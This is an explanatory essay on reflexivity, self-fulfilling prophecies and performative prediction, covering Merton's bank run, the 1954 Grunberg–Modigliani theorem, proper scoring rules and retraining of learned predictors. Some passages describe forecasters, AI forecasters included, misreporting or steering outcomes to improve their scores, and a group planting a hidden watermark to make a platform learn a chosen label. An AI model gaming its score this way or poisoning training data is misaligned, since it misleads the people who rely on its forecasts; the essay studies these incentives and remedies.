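# Reflexivity and the Lucas critique: why models of social systems break when people react to them

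## When the people in a model react to the model

Reflexivity is the two-way influence between what people believe about a social system and how that system behaves. It is a problem for anyone who models people, markets or institutions, because the people being modelled can learn about the model, or about a forecast or policy based on it, and then act differently. A model that fitted the facts before people reacted may no longer fit afterwards. Sociologists, economists and computer scientists have run into this problem separately, mostly under different names.

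The best-known illustration is the Last National Bank, a fictional bank in the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns. Some depositors queue to take their money out, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton states explicitly that the rumour was false at the start and that the bank would otherwise have survived for many years. The belief that the bank would fail was enough to cause its failure because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once.

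Merton contrasted such cases with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions. Similarly, a forecast of rain changes how many people carry umbrellas but does not change the rain. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already distinguished between natural and social forecasting in 1928. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he held that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome, and he concluded that economic forecasting could not work. The distinction is not quite as clean as he made it, because climate forecasts can inform policies that then affect the climate, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. But that influence also depends on people reading the forecast and deciding to act.

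### The terms, by example

A model is a description of some part of the world that keeps certain details and leaves out the rest. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave the example of a medical system that works out drug doses, whose designers would include the patient's weight but leave out the patient's taste in music. They might assume that the body absorbs the drug in proportion to weight. The number of milligrams per kilogram would then be a parameter, which is a number the model holds fixed while other quantities vary.

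*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sets out a small model of a bank. The bank holds cash C and loans L, and owes its depositors D, which is more than C. The loans will eventually pay back θ times L. If depositors ask for more than C today, a receiver takes over the bank, and the loans lose a fraction ρ of their value because they are worth less in anyone else's hands. Suppose, for example, that C = 20, L = 80, D = 90, θ = 1 and ρ = 0.2. If the depositors wait, the bank has 100 to meet claims of 90 and pays everyone in full. If they all rush to withdraw, those at the front of the queue take the 20 in cash, the receiver gets 0.8 × 80 = 64 from the loans, and the holders of the remaining 70 in deposits recover about 91 cents on the dollar.

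A depositor who expects the others to run therefore does better to run as well, while one who expects them to stay gains nothing by leaving. Both patterns of behaviour are equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. Depositors' expectations determine whether the bank fails only when θ is between (D − C)/L, which is 0.875 here, and (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L), which is about 1.09. Below the first figure, the bank is insolvent and fails whatever anyone believes. At or above the second, a run cannot sustain itself because even the latecomers get all their money back.

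A policy rule is a systematic way of choosing an action in each situation. The bank's president follows a policy rule if he shuts the doors whenever cash falls below a tenth of deposits, whereas shutting them this Wednesday is a single action. Depositors who know the rule will take it into account, quite possibly by withdrawing their money early.

The usual example of fixed points and rational expectations is farming, which Thomas Sargent, a pioneer of rational expectations theory, uses in an article for the online library Econlib. The price of a crop depends on how much land farmers plant, and that depends on the price they expect to get. Suppose the price at harvest equals 12 minus half the price that farmers expected when they sowed. This formula is a response function, which gives the outcome that each possible prediction produces. If farmers expect 10, they plant heavily, and the glut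 brings the price down to 7. If they expect 4, they plant little and get 10. If they expect 8, they get 8. Eight is the fixed point, the prediction that the response function returns unchanged, so it comes true after people act on it. The bank had two fixed points, one where everybody expects calm and one where everybody expects a run.

Rational expectations is the assumption that people's forecasts match, on average, what the model itself implies. The economist John Muth proposed it in the early 1960s. If the weather pushes the crop price up to 9 in a dry year and down to 7 in a wet one, farmers with rational expectations still forecast 8, which is too low in dry years and too high in wet ones. Sargent defends the assumption by arguing that people who must forecast the same price repeatedly have good reason to eliminate avoidable errors. That argument is more persuasive for a crop sown every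 spring than for an event that happens once.

### How a model reaches the people it describes

A model can change how people behave only if it reaches them, which it does by four main routes.

A model most directly affects the people it describes when its predictions are published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner borrow a distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in the 1950s between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which may. For example, if a navigation service announces that a road is quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

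A model can also affect people who have never seen it if someone bases a policy on it. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose scoring model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. Governments face a version of this problem on a larger scale when they estimate how households and firms behaved under one policy and use the estimate to design another. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

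The trouble may instead start when somebody attaches a reward to a single quantity in the model. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, and offer the high-risk ones extra care. As Fybish and Susnjak observe, a patient who knows this might exaggerate his symptoms, or understate the help he has at home, to get the follow-up visits. This raises his score without raising his real risk. Goodhart's law is the usual name for this problem, in which a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

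Finally, people may use the whole model to guide their decisions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), by the sociologist Michael Biggs, describes how people believe that a theory is a true model of society and act accordingly, and society comes to conform to it. His examples are Marxism, whose believers may stir up the revolution it predicts, and neoclassical economics. Anyone who trusts an economic theory's price predictions has a financial motive to trade on them, and enough such trading could move prices towards those predictions.

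In practice the routes overlap. A lender that adopts a credit score bases its policy on it, and the score becomes a target once borrowers learn what raises it. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because they call for different remedies. A forecaster can sometimes keep a prediction private, but secrecy doesn't help a borrower who is charged a higher rate because of a score.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating effects

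Performativity is the causal effect of a prediction or model on the thing it describes. The effect is self-fulfilling when it moves the outcome towards the prediction, and self-negating when it moves the outcome away. Merton called a self-negating prediction a "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. The crowded road is a self-negating case. Video recommendations tend to be self-fulfilling. A platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, so it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely.

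Medicine has both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions, and they distort a model's record in opposite directions. If a hospital responds to a high readmission score with extra care, and the care works, the patient stays at home and the prediction looks like a mistake, even though it led to the care that helped. If a model puts a patient's chance of death very high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies the prediction looks correct. Nobody can tell from that death alone whether the patient would have lived with treatment, and if the hospital adds the case to the data for the next version of the model, any error becomes harder to find. Merton called this a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the course of events as proof that he was right all along.

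In principle, we can tell a self-fulfilling prophecy from a correct judgment by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. Biggs includes this test in his definition. If a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and the pupil does well, the prophecy was self-fulfilling only if a lower opinion would have led to worse results. Otherwise the teacher had judged correctly. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the direction of cause and effect. He therefore excludes British drivers keeping to the left, because they do so expecting others to and know that this is the reason.

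Merton described a real case that offers something like the missing comparison. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Men shut out of the unions, and so out of many jobs, took what work they could find, which often meant replacing strikers. Merton reported that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted them.

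Merton's parable is less accurate as a description of what usually happened in bank runs. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that runs had brought down many solvent banks in the Great Depression, but later research has put more weight on bad loans and thin capital. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. More of these banks survived than failed. Among the weakest tenth of banks, judged by their balance sheets before the run, 59% of runs ended in failure, while the strongest tenth seldom failed. The runs closest to Merton's story are 53 that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of these, or about six, ended in failure, and the banks that failed were already weak or fraudulent. Even the Chicago panic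 of June 1932, which Biggs takes to be the setting of the parable, seems to have destroyed only banks that were already in trouble.

Six banks is a small sample, and a reporter in 1893 may not have known what started a run. Depositors' beliefs could still harm strong banks, which survived because their owners put in more money, other banks lent to them, or they temporarily suspended withdrawals. Of the runs that did not end in failure, 28% still led to such a suspension. So the mechanism that Merton described was real, but people had found ways to interrupt it. The record is evidence against the idea that a rumour can bring down any bank, however strong.

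An experiment that Biggs reports supports the same conclusion. The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts let visitors listen to and download songs on a website that showed how many times each song had been downloaded. Partway through, they reversed the ranking so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. Downloads of the worst songs rose and downloads of the best fell. Over time the very best songs climbed back up, so quality still mattered, although beliefs about popularity had a large effect.

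### Reaction, ordinary error and proof

Most errors in models have nothing to do with people reacting to the model. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. Smith, who tells the story, also mentions traffic lights that fail to detect bicycles because bicycles contain too little metal. In both cases, the designers left something out. The radar does not affect the moon, so once engineers know about the problem, they can correct the model and expect the correction to last.

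Missing data, poor measurement and outside changes can make a model wrong whether or not anyone uses it. If a hospital's patients grow older, for example, its readmission model will drift out of date even if the hospital never uses it. When people react to a model, the change happens because the model is in use. Collecting more data from before anyone used the model can fix a small sample, but it does little for a model that people are reacting to, because they weren't yet reacting when those data were collected. A correction may not last either, because people can also react to the corrected model.

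Both kinds of error limit what a mathematical proof of safety can establish. Such a proof shows that a system will always meet its specification, a formal statement of what counts as acceptable, if the world behaves as the model describes. Smith pointed out that programmers write the program and the specification in terms of the same model, so a proof shows that the two agree, but not that the model matches the world. A proof of correctness for the Thule system would probably not have revealed that its model left out the moon. Current proposals for AI safety depend on the same condition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a safety guarantee relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and requires this model to cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global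 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as offering a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". Suppose a bank has proof that it will never run out of cash, on the assumption that customers withdraw no more than a fifth of their deposits in a day. In the bank run Merton described, the proof would still be valid, but the bank would run out of cash because its depositors had stopped behaving as the proof assumed.

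## Whether a published prediction can still come true

In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service issued monthly forecasts of the American economy, using three indices of speculation, business and money. Oskar Morgenstern objected in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that the economy was too complex to follow the regular patterns the Service was looking for. He also objected that people's reactions to a widely accepted forecast "doom it to failure", which would have applied even if the patterns were real. He compared this problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man's best move depends on what he thinks the other expects him to do.

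A forecast can change the outcome and still come true. In the summer of 1929, an assistant at the Service noticed that its charts pointed to a sharp downturn. The economist W. L. Crum reportedly kept this out of the published report, partly because he feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential body would harm the markets. If he was right, publishing the forecast would have helped it come true. So a forecaster needs to know whether any forecast would match the outcome it produces.

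### The 1954 theorem

Grunberg and Modigliani studied this problem for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon studied it for elections in a paper published the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could make a perfect private prediction, which the people concerned never hear, and asked whether a public prediction could also come true.

Let R(y) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction y. For a vote share or a probability, y and R(y) both lie between 0 and 1. The prediction comes true if R(y) = y. At least one such y exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps.

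To prove this, let g(y) = R(y) − y, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the prediction. At y = 0, g equals R(0), which cannot be negative. At y = 1, g equals R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Since g is continuous, it must equal zero at some y from 0 to 1, where R(y) = y. On a graph, R is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch or cross the diagonal on which the outcome equals the prediction. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result to predictions of several quantities at once.

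Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that if a forecast y is published, her share becomes R(y) = 0.3 + 0.5y. Some voters like to back a winner, so each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to her share. If the forecaster publishes 52%, she gets 56%, and the forecast is four points too low. If the forecaster publishes 56%, she gets 58%, so the forecast is closer but still too low. The forecast is correct when y = 0.3 + 0.5y, which gives y = 0.6, so if the forecaster publishes 60%, she gets 60%.

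The same reasoning works when voters react against the forecast. If R(y) = 0.9 − 0.5y, publishing 52% yields 64%, but publishing 60% again yields 60%. Self-negating reactions alone therefore do not establish Morgenstern's conclusion.

The first formula describes a bandwagon effect and the second an underdog effect. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining in the polls. The experiment found no evidence of an underdog effect. These results support an upward slope, though the figure of 0.5 is only an illustration.

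The theorem established that a correct public prediction was possible, and economists later built a good deal on it. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, trace Muth's theory of rational expectations back to the 1954 papers and argue that the theory took for granted that people's reactions would not matter. They also note that both Modigliani and Simon had a low opinion of rational expectations. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

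### Reactions that jump

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simple case in which no forecast is right. A forecaster publishes the probability of a large outbreak. If it is above one half, officials order social distancing, which prevents the outbreak. Otherwise they do nothing and the outbreak happens. An outbreak is therefore certain after a forecast of 30% but does not happen after a forecast of 80%. R, the probability of an outbreak given the forecast, equals 1 for forecasts up to one half and 0 above it, so its graph jumps over the diagonal, where the forecast would be correct, without touching it.

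Researchers disagree about how often real reactions jump like this. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, argued that they often do. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, recounts Henshel's example of a shop that charges $39.99 because many customers will not pay $40. Demand falls abruptly at $40 instead of declining smoothly. Henshel suggested that the theorem might be logically faultless but apply to an "empty set" of real cases.

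Critics also note that votes come in whole numbers. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so R cannot be continuous. The cosmologist John Barrow similarly objected that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete choices. They are right, but this matters little in a large electorate. If adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast will be wrong by at most one vote. Rounding polls to whole percentages, as newspapers do, is also a small problem as long as voters react gradually.

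A large jump in R can leave the forecaster with no correct forecast, but only if the jump is downward, so that a slightly higher forecast produces a much lower outcome. The graph of R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. An upward jump cannot carry it from above to below, so if all the jumps are upward, there must still be a fixed point. A fixed point therefore still exists when voters suddenly rush to support a candidate who passes 50% in the polls, but it may not exist when people suddenly decide to prevent whatever the forecaster predicted.

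Such a jump is most likely when one body decides for everybody, or when many people share a threshold. If thousands of households each stay at home at a different level of predicted risk, their combined reaction will be fairly smooth. Even the officials' reaction becomes continuous if they are slightly unpredictable. Suppose the chance that they order distancing rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 45% to 55%. A forecast of 50% is then correct, because they act half the time. But that forecast makes both outcomes equally likely, so it is of little use to anyone planning hospital beds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that learned predictors can be accurate in a statistical sense however people react.

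Some people may set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, and they accepted that no public prediction could then succeed. They thought such cases unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees. He suggests that firms facing a price cap may deliberately produce less than the government's economists predicted, so that the resulting shortage discredits the cap. He admits this would be hard to verify because the firms would hide it, so for now it is only a plausible explanation of some shortages.

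Harel also considers reactions that nobody could have foreseen. A physicist might predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and an engineer might respond by inventing a way to deflect it. The forecaster cannot work out R if it depends on an invention that does not exist yet. But Harel acknowledges that inventions can also make private predictions wrong.

### Forecasts conditional on the action

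The outbreak forecaster can avoid the problem by making a conditional forecast, which predicts the outcome given a stated action. She can say that there will be few cases if officials order distancing and many if they do not. Officials who want few cases then order distancing, few cases follow, and both statements are correct. Projections of global temperature under different levels of air pollution are also conditional forecasts, as are many epidemic scenarios.

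A forecast that is conditional on an official action works only if publishing it affects the outcome through that action alone. If a frightening forecast also leads families to stay at home before officials have decided anything, the number of cases without an official order will depend on what the forecaster said. She would then have to include the families' behaviour among her conditions.

Hidden information can also make the outcome of a given action vary with the forecast, even when the forecast affects nothing except the action. Suppose officials respond both to the forecast and to private reports on how full hospitals are. If they order distancing despite a mild forecast, the private reports were probably bad, so more cases are likely than if they had ordered it after an alarming forecast.

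Boeken and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when the forecaster knows only which things affect which. If the forecast and the outcome remain connected once the action is known, some system with that pattern of causes has no correct conditional forecast. Other systems with the same pattern may still have one, but the forecaster cannot assume that hers does. They concede that the conditions may be hard to justify in practice. A conditional forecast also leaves out which action people will take, and a forecaster who predicts that too may face the original problem again.

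### Rewarding an honest forecaster

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a forecaster may have a reason not to give it. Organisations often assess forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that awards points once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for instance, is −(f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is strictly proper, which means a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score only by reporting her true belief.

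Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can score better by lying when somebody acts on the forecast. Suppose a manager must choose between two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance, and picks whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster honestly reports 50% and 25%, the manager picks the better project and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If she reports 20% and 25% instead, the manager picks the worse project and her expected score rises to about −0.19, because a project that usually fails is easier to predict than one that could go either way. Nobody detects the lie because it concerns the project the manager turned down.

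They also prove that no ordinary scoring rule, meaning one that uses only the forecast for the chosen action and the outcome that follows, solves this in general. The proof uses a decision process that selects an easily predicted action only if the forecaster makes a small error about it, and otherwise selects one that is hard to predict. Under any rule that rewards accuracy in the usual way, the forecaster can then score higher by making the small error than by reporting the truth. The theorem rules out a single rule that works for every way of turning forecasts into actions, so a particular decision-maker may still be able to find a rule that works.

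One remedy is to give the forecaster a stake in the result. If success is worth 1 to the manager, the forecaster could receive the same amount plus a small bonus for accuracy, say 0.2 × (1 − (f − y)²). An honest forecast then earns the forecaster 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 on average, and the lie earns about 0.41. The bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference between the projects, so the manager needs to know roughly how large that difference is. The manager must also reliably choose the action that the forecast favours.

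The other remedy is to stop rewarding easy predictions. If p is the true chance of success and f is the forecast probability, the expected Brier penalty is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect forecast. Boeken and colleagues estimate the first term alone from repeated outcomes. In the manager's case, this term is zero whether or not the forecaster lies, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying, but she loses by it only if the manager sometimes chooses the project with the lower rating. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action in the data, so it suits forecasts of daily traffic better than forecasts of a pandemic.

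### Finding a fixed point and choosing one

A forecaster can know that a correct prediction exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe her. In the election example, suppose that half the voters ignore the forecast and split 52% to 48%, as they would have without it. The response function becomes R(y) = 0.41 + 0.25y, and the correct forecast falls from 60% to about 54.7%. If the forecaster overestimates her influence and publishes 60%, the candidate will get 56%.

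Repeated attempts may help a forecaster publish a correct prediction. Palacio-Vera built a model in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. When enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, the forecaster can make a correct public prediction even without knowing how much people believe her. When nearly everyone copies everyone else, as in a bank run, her credibility is decisive, and if people believe her fully, she can bring about an outcome that she could not have predicted privately. But a given election happens only once, so its forecaster cannot learn from repeated failures.

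There may also be several fixed points. In the bank example, either a forecast of calm or a forecast of a run would come true if published. The forecaster therefore cannot use accuracy to choose between them, even though her choice determines whether the run happens.

A forecaster whose pay depends on her score may not publish a fixed point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers an event whose probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If the probability starts at 60% and moves a quarter of the way, announcing 60% leaves it unchanged and is correct. But she gets the best Brier score, on average, by announcing 65%, which raises the true probability to 61.25%. Her forecast is then slightly wrong, but the event is slightly more predictable. Chan finds that fining forecasters for misreporting reduces the exaggeration but does not eliminate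 it. Combining such fines with fixed pay does eliminate it, if an auditor can tell what the original probability was.

AI systems trained to forecast could have the same incentive. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose a training method that treats the outcome as given at each step, so that the system is not rewarded for influencing it. This leads towards fixed points, but it does not identify which one would be best for the people affected.

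Chan treats any report other than the original probability as manipulation, but acknowledges that the label is hard to apply when every possible forecast would change the outcome. The election forecaster faces this problem at the figures she is most likely to consider. Publishing 60% gives the candidate eight points more than silence would, but it is the only forecast that comes true. Publishing her private estimate of 52% gives the candidate four extra points, which makes the estimate wrong.

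## Learned predictors that change the data they are tested on

Unlike an election forecaster, who publishes one number for everybody, a lender or a video platform uses a predictor, a formula that turns data about each person into a separate prediction. Engineers choose the numbers in the formula, called its parameters, by fitting it to past data. Once they deploy it, people react to the predictions, and those reactions show up in the data the engineers next use to test and refit it.

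Standard machine learning theory leaves out this loop because it assumes that the data come from a fixed source. When a deployed predictor gets worse, engineers attribute the decline to "distribution shift" and usually retrain the predictor on newer data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked whether this retraining ever ends, and whether the final predictor is good.

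### The distribution map

Their main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a predictor with parameters θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the predictor does on a single data point z, for example by squaring the difference between the prediction and the outcome. The performative risk of a predictor is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

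PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

E is the average. The parameters θ appear twice because they affect both the predictions and the data. Ordinary training adjusts the first θ and treats the second as fixed.

The sensitivity of the map, ε, measures how strongly people react. If two predictors are a distance d apart, the data they produce can differ by at most ε × d. This difference is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance the points of one data set must move to turn it into the other. When ε is zero, nobody reacts and the problem is ordinary machine learning.

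This framework is more general than the 1954 theorem on public predictions. It allows a predictor to change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes, as when a borrower pays off a credit card to improve his score, and it does not assume that a perfect private prediction is possible. But it does make the simplifying assumptions that the same predictor produces the same data whenever it is deployed, and that people have finished reacting before engineers collect the data.

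### When retraining settles down

Suppose a navigation service predicts how many minutes a trip along a road will take. If it publishes the prediction θ, some drivers choose another route, and the trip takes 60 − 0.5θ minutes on average. Each week the service replaces its prediction with the previous week's average, which is the prediction with the lowest squared error on those data. If it starts at 60, many drivers stay away and trips take 30 minutes. It then predicts 30, drivers come back, and trips take 45. The next averages are 37.5, 41.25 and about 39.4. The error halves every week, and the predictions settle at 40, where θ = 60 − 0.5θ.

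If drivers react three times as strongly, the average becomes 60 − 1.5θ. A correct prediction still exists, at 24 minutes, but retraining moves the predictions away from it. If the first prediction is 30 minutes, the average is 15, and repeated retraining then produces averages of 37.5, 3.75 and about 54.4. Each error is 1.5 times the last and in the opposite direction. The next average would be negative, which is impossible for a travel time, so the formula must fail at such extremes. A real road would presumably swing between empty and jammed. In general, if the average outcome is a + bθ, each round multiplies the error by b, so retraining converges only when b is between −1 and 1.

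Perdomo and colleagues proved a theorem that extends this to predictors with many parameters. The loss must curve upward by at least γ (strong convexity), so that its slope at a distance r from the best parameters is at least γ × r. Moving a data point by a distance d must change the slope by at most β × d (smoothness). Retraining then converges to a single stable predictor if ε < γ/β.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. Let G(θ) be the predictor that results from retraining on the data that θ produced, so a stable predictor is one for which G(θ) = θ. Take any two predictors, θ and φ, and write ‖θ − φ‖ for the distance between them. Their data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slope of the average loss at any given point differs between the two sets of data by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. At G(φ) the slope is zero on φ's data, because G(φ) is the best predictor for those data. On θ's data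 the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βε‖θ − φ‖. Strong convexity means that a point with such a small slope must be near the minimum, which is G(θ), and dividing by γ gives the distance:

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round of retraining brings any two predictors closer together, so they all end up at the same stable point. After k rounds, a predictor's distance from that point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times its starting distance. In the road example, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition is that the size of b is less than 1, which matches the earlier arithmetic.

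Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the three assumptions is dropped. Strong convexity is the hardest to defend, since neural networks generally lack it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions of the theorem that require convexity in the predictions instead of the parameters, a much easier condition to satisfy.

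Retraining more cautiously can sometimes make predictions converge even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If the service with the strongly reacting drivers moves its prediction only a fifth of the way towards each new average, the prediction goes from 30 to 27 and then to 25.5, and its error halves each week. Averaging over older data also damps the swings. Drivers who react slowly can have the same effect. If each week's average moves only a fifth of the way towards its eventual value, full retraining produces the same sequence.

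### Learning and steering

A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. In the road example the same predictor is both stable and optimal, because a different prediction changes the average trip but not how much trips vary. The stable and optimal predictors differ for yes-or-no events, because these are easier to predict when their probability is close to 0 or 1.

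Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic fits a video platform. Suppose visitors would click on 70% of comedy videos and 30% of lectures if the platform scored both at 50%. The platform shows videos with higher scores more prominently, so each extra percentage point in the score adds 0.2 points to the click rate. This example follows only comedy, because the rates for lectures are as far below 50% as those for comedy are above it. If the platform scores comedy videos at 70%, visitors click on 74%. If it retrains and scores them at 74%, visitors click on 74.8%. With further retraining, the scores settle at 75%, which gives the stable predictor an expected squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

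The optimal score is about 83.3%. Visitors then click on only 76.7% of the comedy videos, so the score is almost seven points too high, but the expected squared error falls to 0.1833. The score is ½ + θ and the click rate is ½ + μ + εθ, with μ and ε both 0.2 here. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). Chan's forecaster also exaggerated because doing so made the event more predictable.

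Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering the loss. Let φ be the predictor now in use and let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of θ on the data D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term covers learning, which means fitting the current data, and the bracket covers steering, which means moving people towards more predictable behaviour. When the platform raises its comedy score from 75% to 83.3%, the first term worsens from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but steering subtracts 0.0111. An engineer would therefore reject the new scores after testing them on stored data, but keep them after testing them on live visitors. Neither test measures whether visitors like seeing fewer lectures.

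A predictor's stability is easy to check by collecting new data, retraining, and seeing whether anything changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the predictor that produced them. Checking that a predictor is optimal is much harder, since it requires knowing what data every alternative would have produced. If people react weakly, this difficulty may not matter much, because a stable predictor is within 2Lε/γ of an optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. If they react strongly, though, retraining may settle on a predictor far from the best.

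Engineers looking for the optimal predictor can skip some live trials. They can use data collected under one predictor to measure how well another would do if the data stayed the same. If they know L (how sensitive the loss is to the data) and ε (how sensitive the data are to the predictor), they can also calculate the most the alternative could gain by changing the data. They can discard it if even that gain would not make it better than the predictor already tried. The search is still very slow when there are many parameters. A faster approach is to assume a formula for how people react and fit it to the data, but if the formula is wrong, more data will not remove the resulting error.

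### People who change their own data

Strategic classification is the most common formula of this kind. It assumes that each person knows the predictor and changes his characteristics from x to whichever x′ gives the highest value of

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is the benefit he gets from the prediction and c is the cost of the change. Suppose f(x′) = θx′ and c(x, x′) = (k/2)(x′ − x)², so that large changes cost disproportionately more. The best choice is then x′ = x + θ/k. The sensitivity of the data is 1/k, so retraining is more likely to converge when people find their characteristics hard to change. With this kind of reasoning, Perdomo and colleagues gave the first guarantee that retraining can cope with strategic behaviour.

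The assumptions are less convincing when there is a cut-off. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 600, and a loan is worth the effort of raising one's score by up to 50 points. The assumptions then imply that everyone between 550 and 599 moves to exactly 600 and everyone below 550 does nothing, but real applicants are unlikely to divide so neatly. If the changes are cosmetic, the bank can restore its old standard by moving the cut-off to 650, but an honest applicant with a score of 620 must then raise it by 30 points to get a loan he would previously have got without any effort. Researchers call this extra effort the social burden.

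According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Jagadeesan and colleagues found two further problems in 2021. Stable predictors can cease to exist if even a small fraction of people do not behave strategically. And among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the standard one leads to the decision rules that impose the greatest social burden. Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed adding some randomness to people's responses, which gives more robust results. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that institutions usually keep their predictors private, so applicants have to guess what would help. Some changes also do reduce the risk, as when a borrower pays off his debts to improve his score.

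People can also act together to influence a predictor. In a model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a group adds an unusual signal to its data, such as a hidden watermark in its videos, and attaches the label it wants the platform to learn. If the group supplies a fraction α of the data, and a fraction ξ of ordinary data carries the signal, the platform gives the desired prediction to items with the signal with a probability of at least 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α. If the group supplies 1% of the data and one ordinary item in a thousand carries the signal, this lower bound is about 90%. The result assumes that the platform fits its data perfectly and that members can change the labels, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that weaker versions hold without either assumption.

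### How far a search engine can steer its users

A small lender may have to take borrowers' behaviour as it finds it, while a dominant platform can change what millions of people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this difference. For each user u, let z(u) be the data that the user produces now, and z_f(u) the data the same user would produce if the firm took the action f. The firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause:

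P = max over f of the average over u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

A firm with no performative power can learn about its users but cannot change their behavior. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users can freely leave either one. Measuring the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on a firm's performative power. For example, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner used an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average.

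In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on search results against the background of a European competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down the page.

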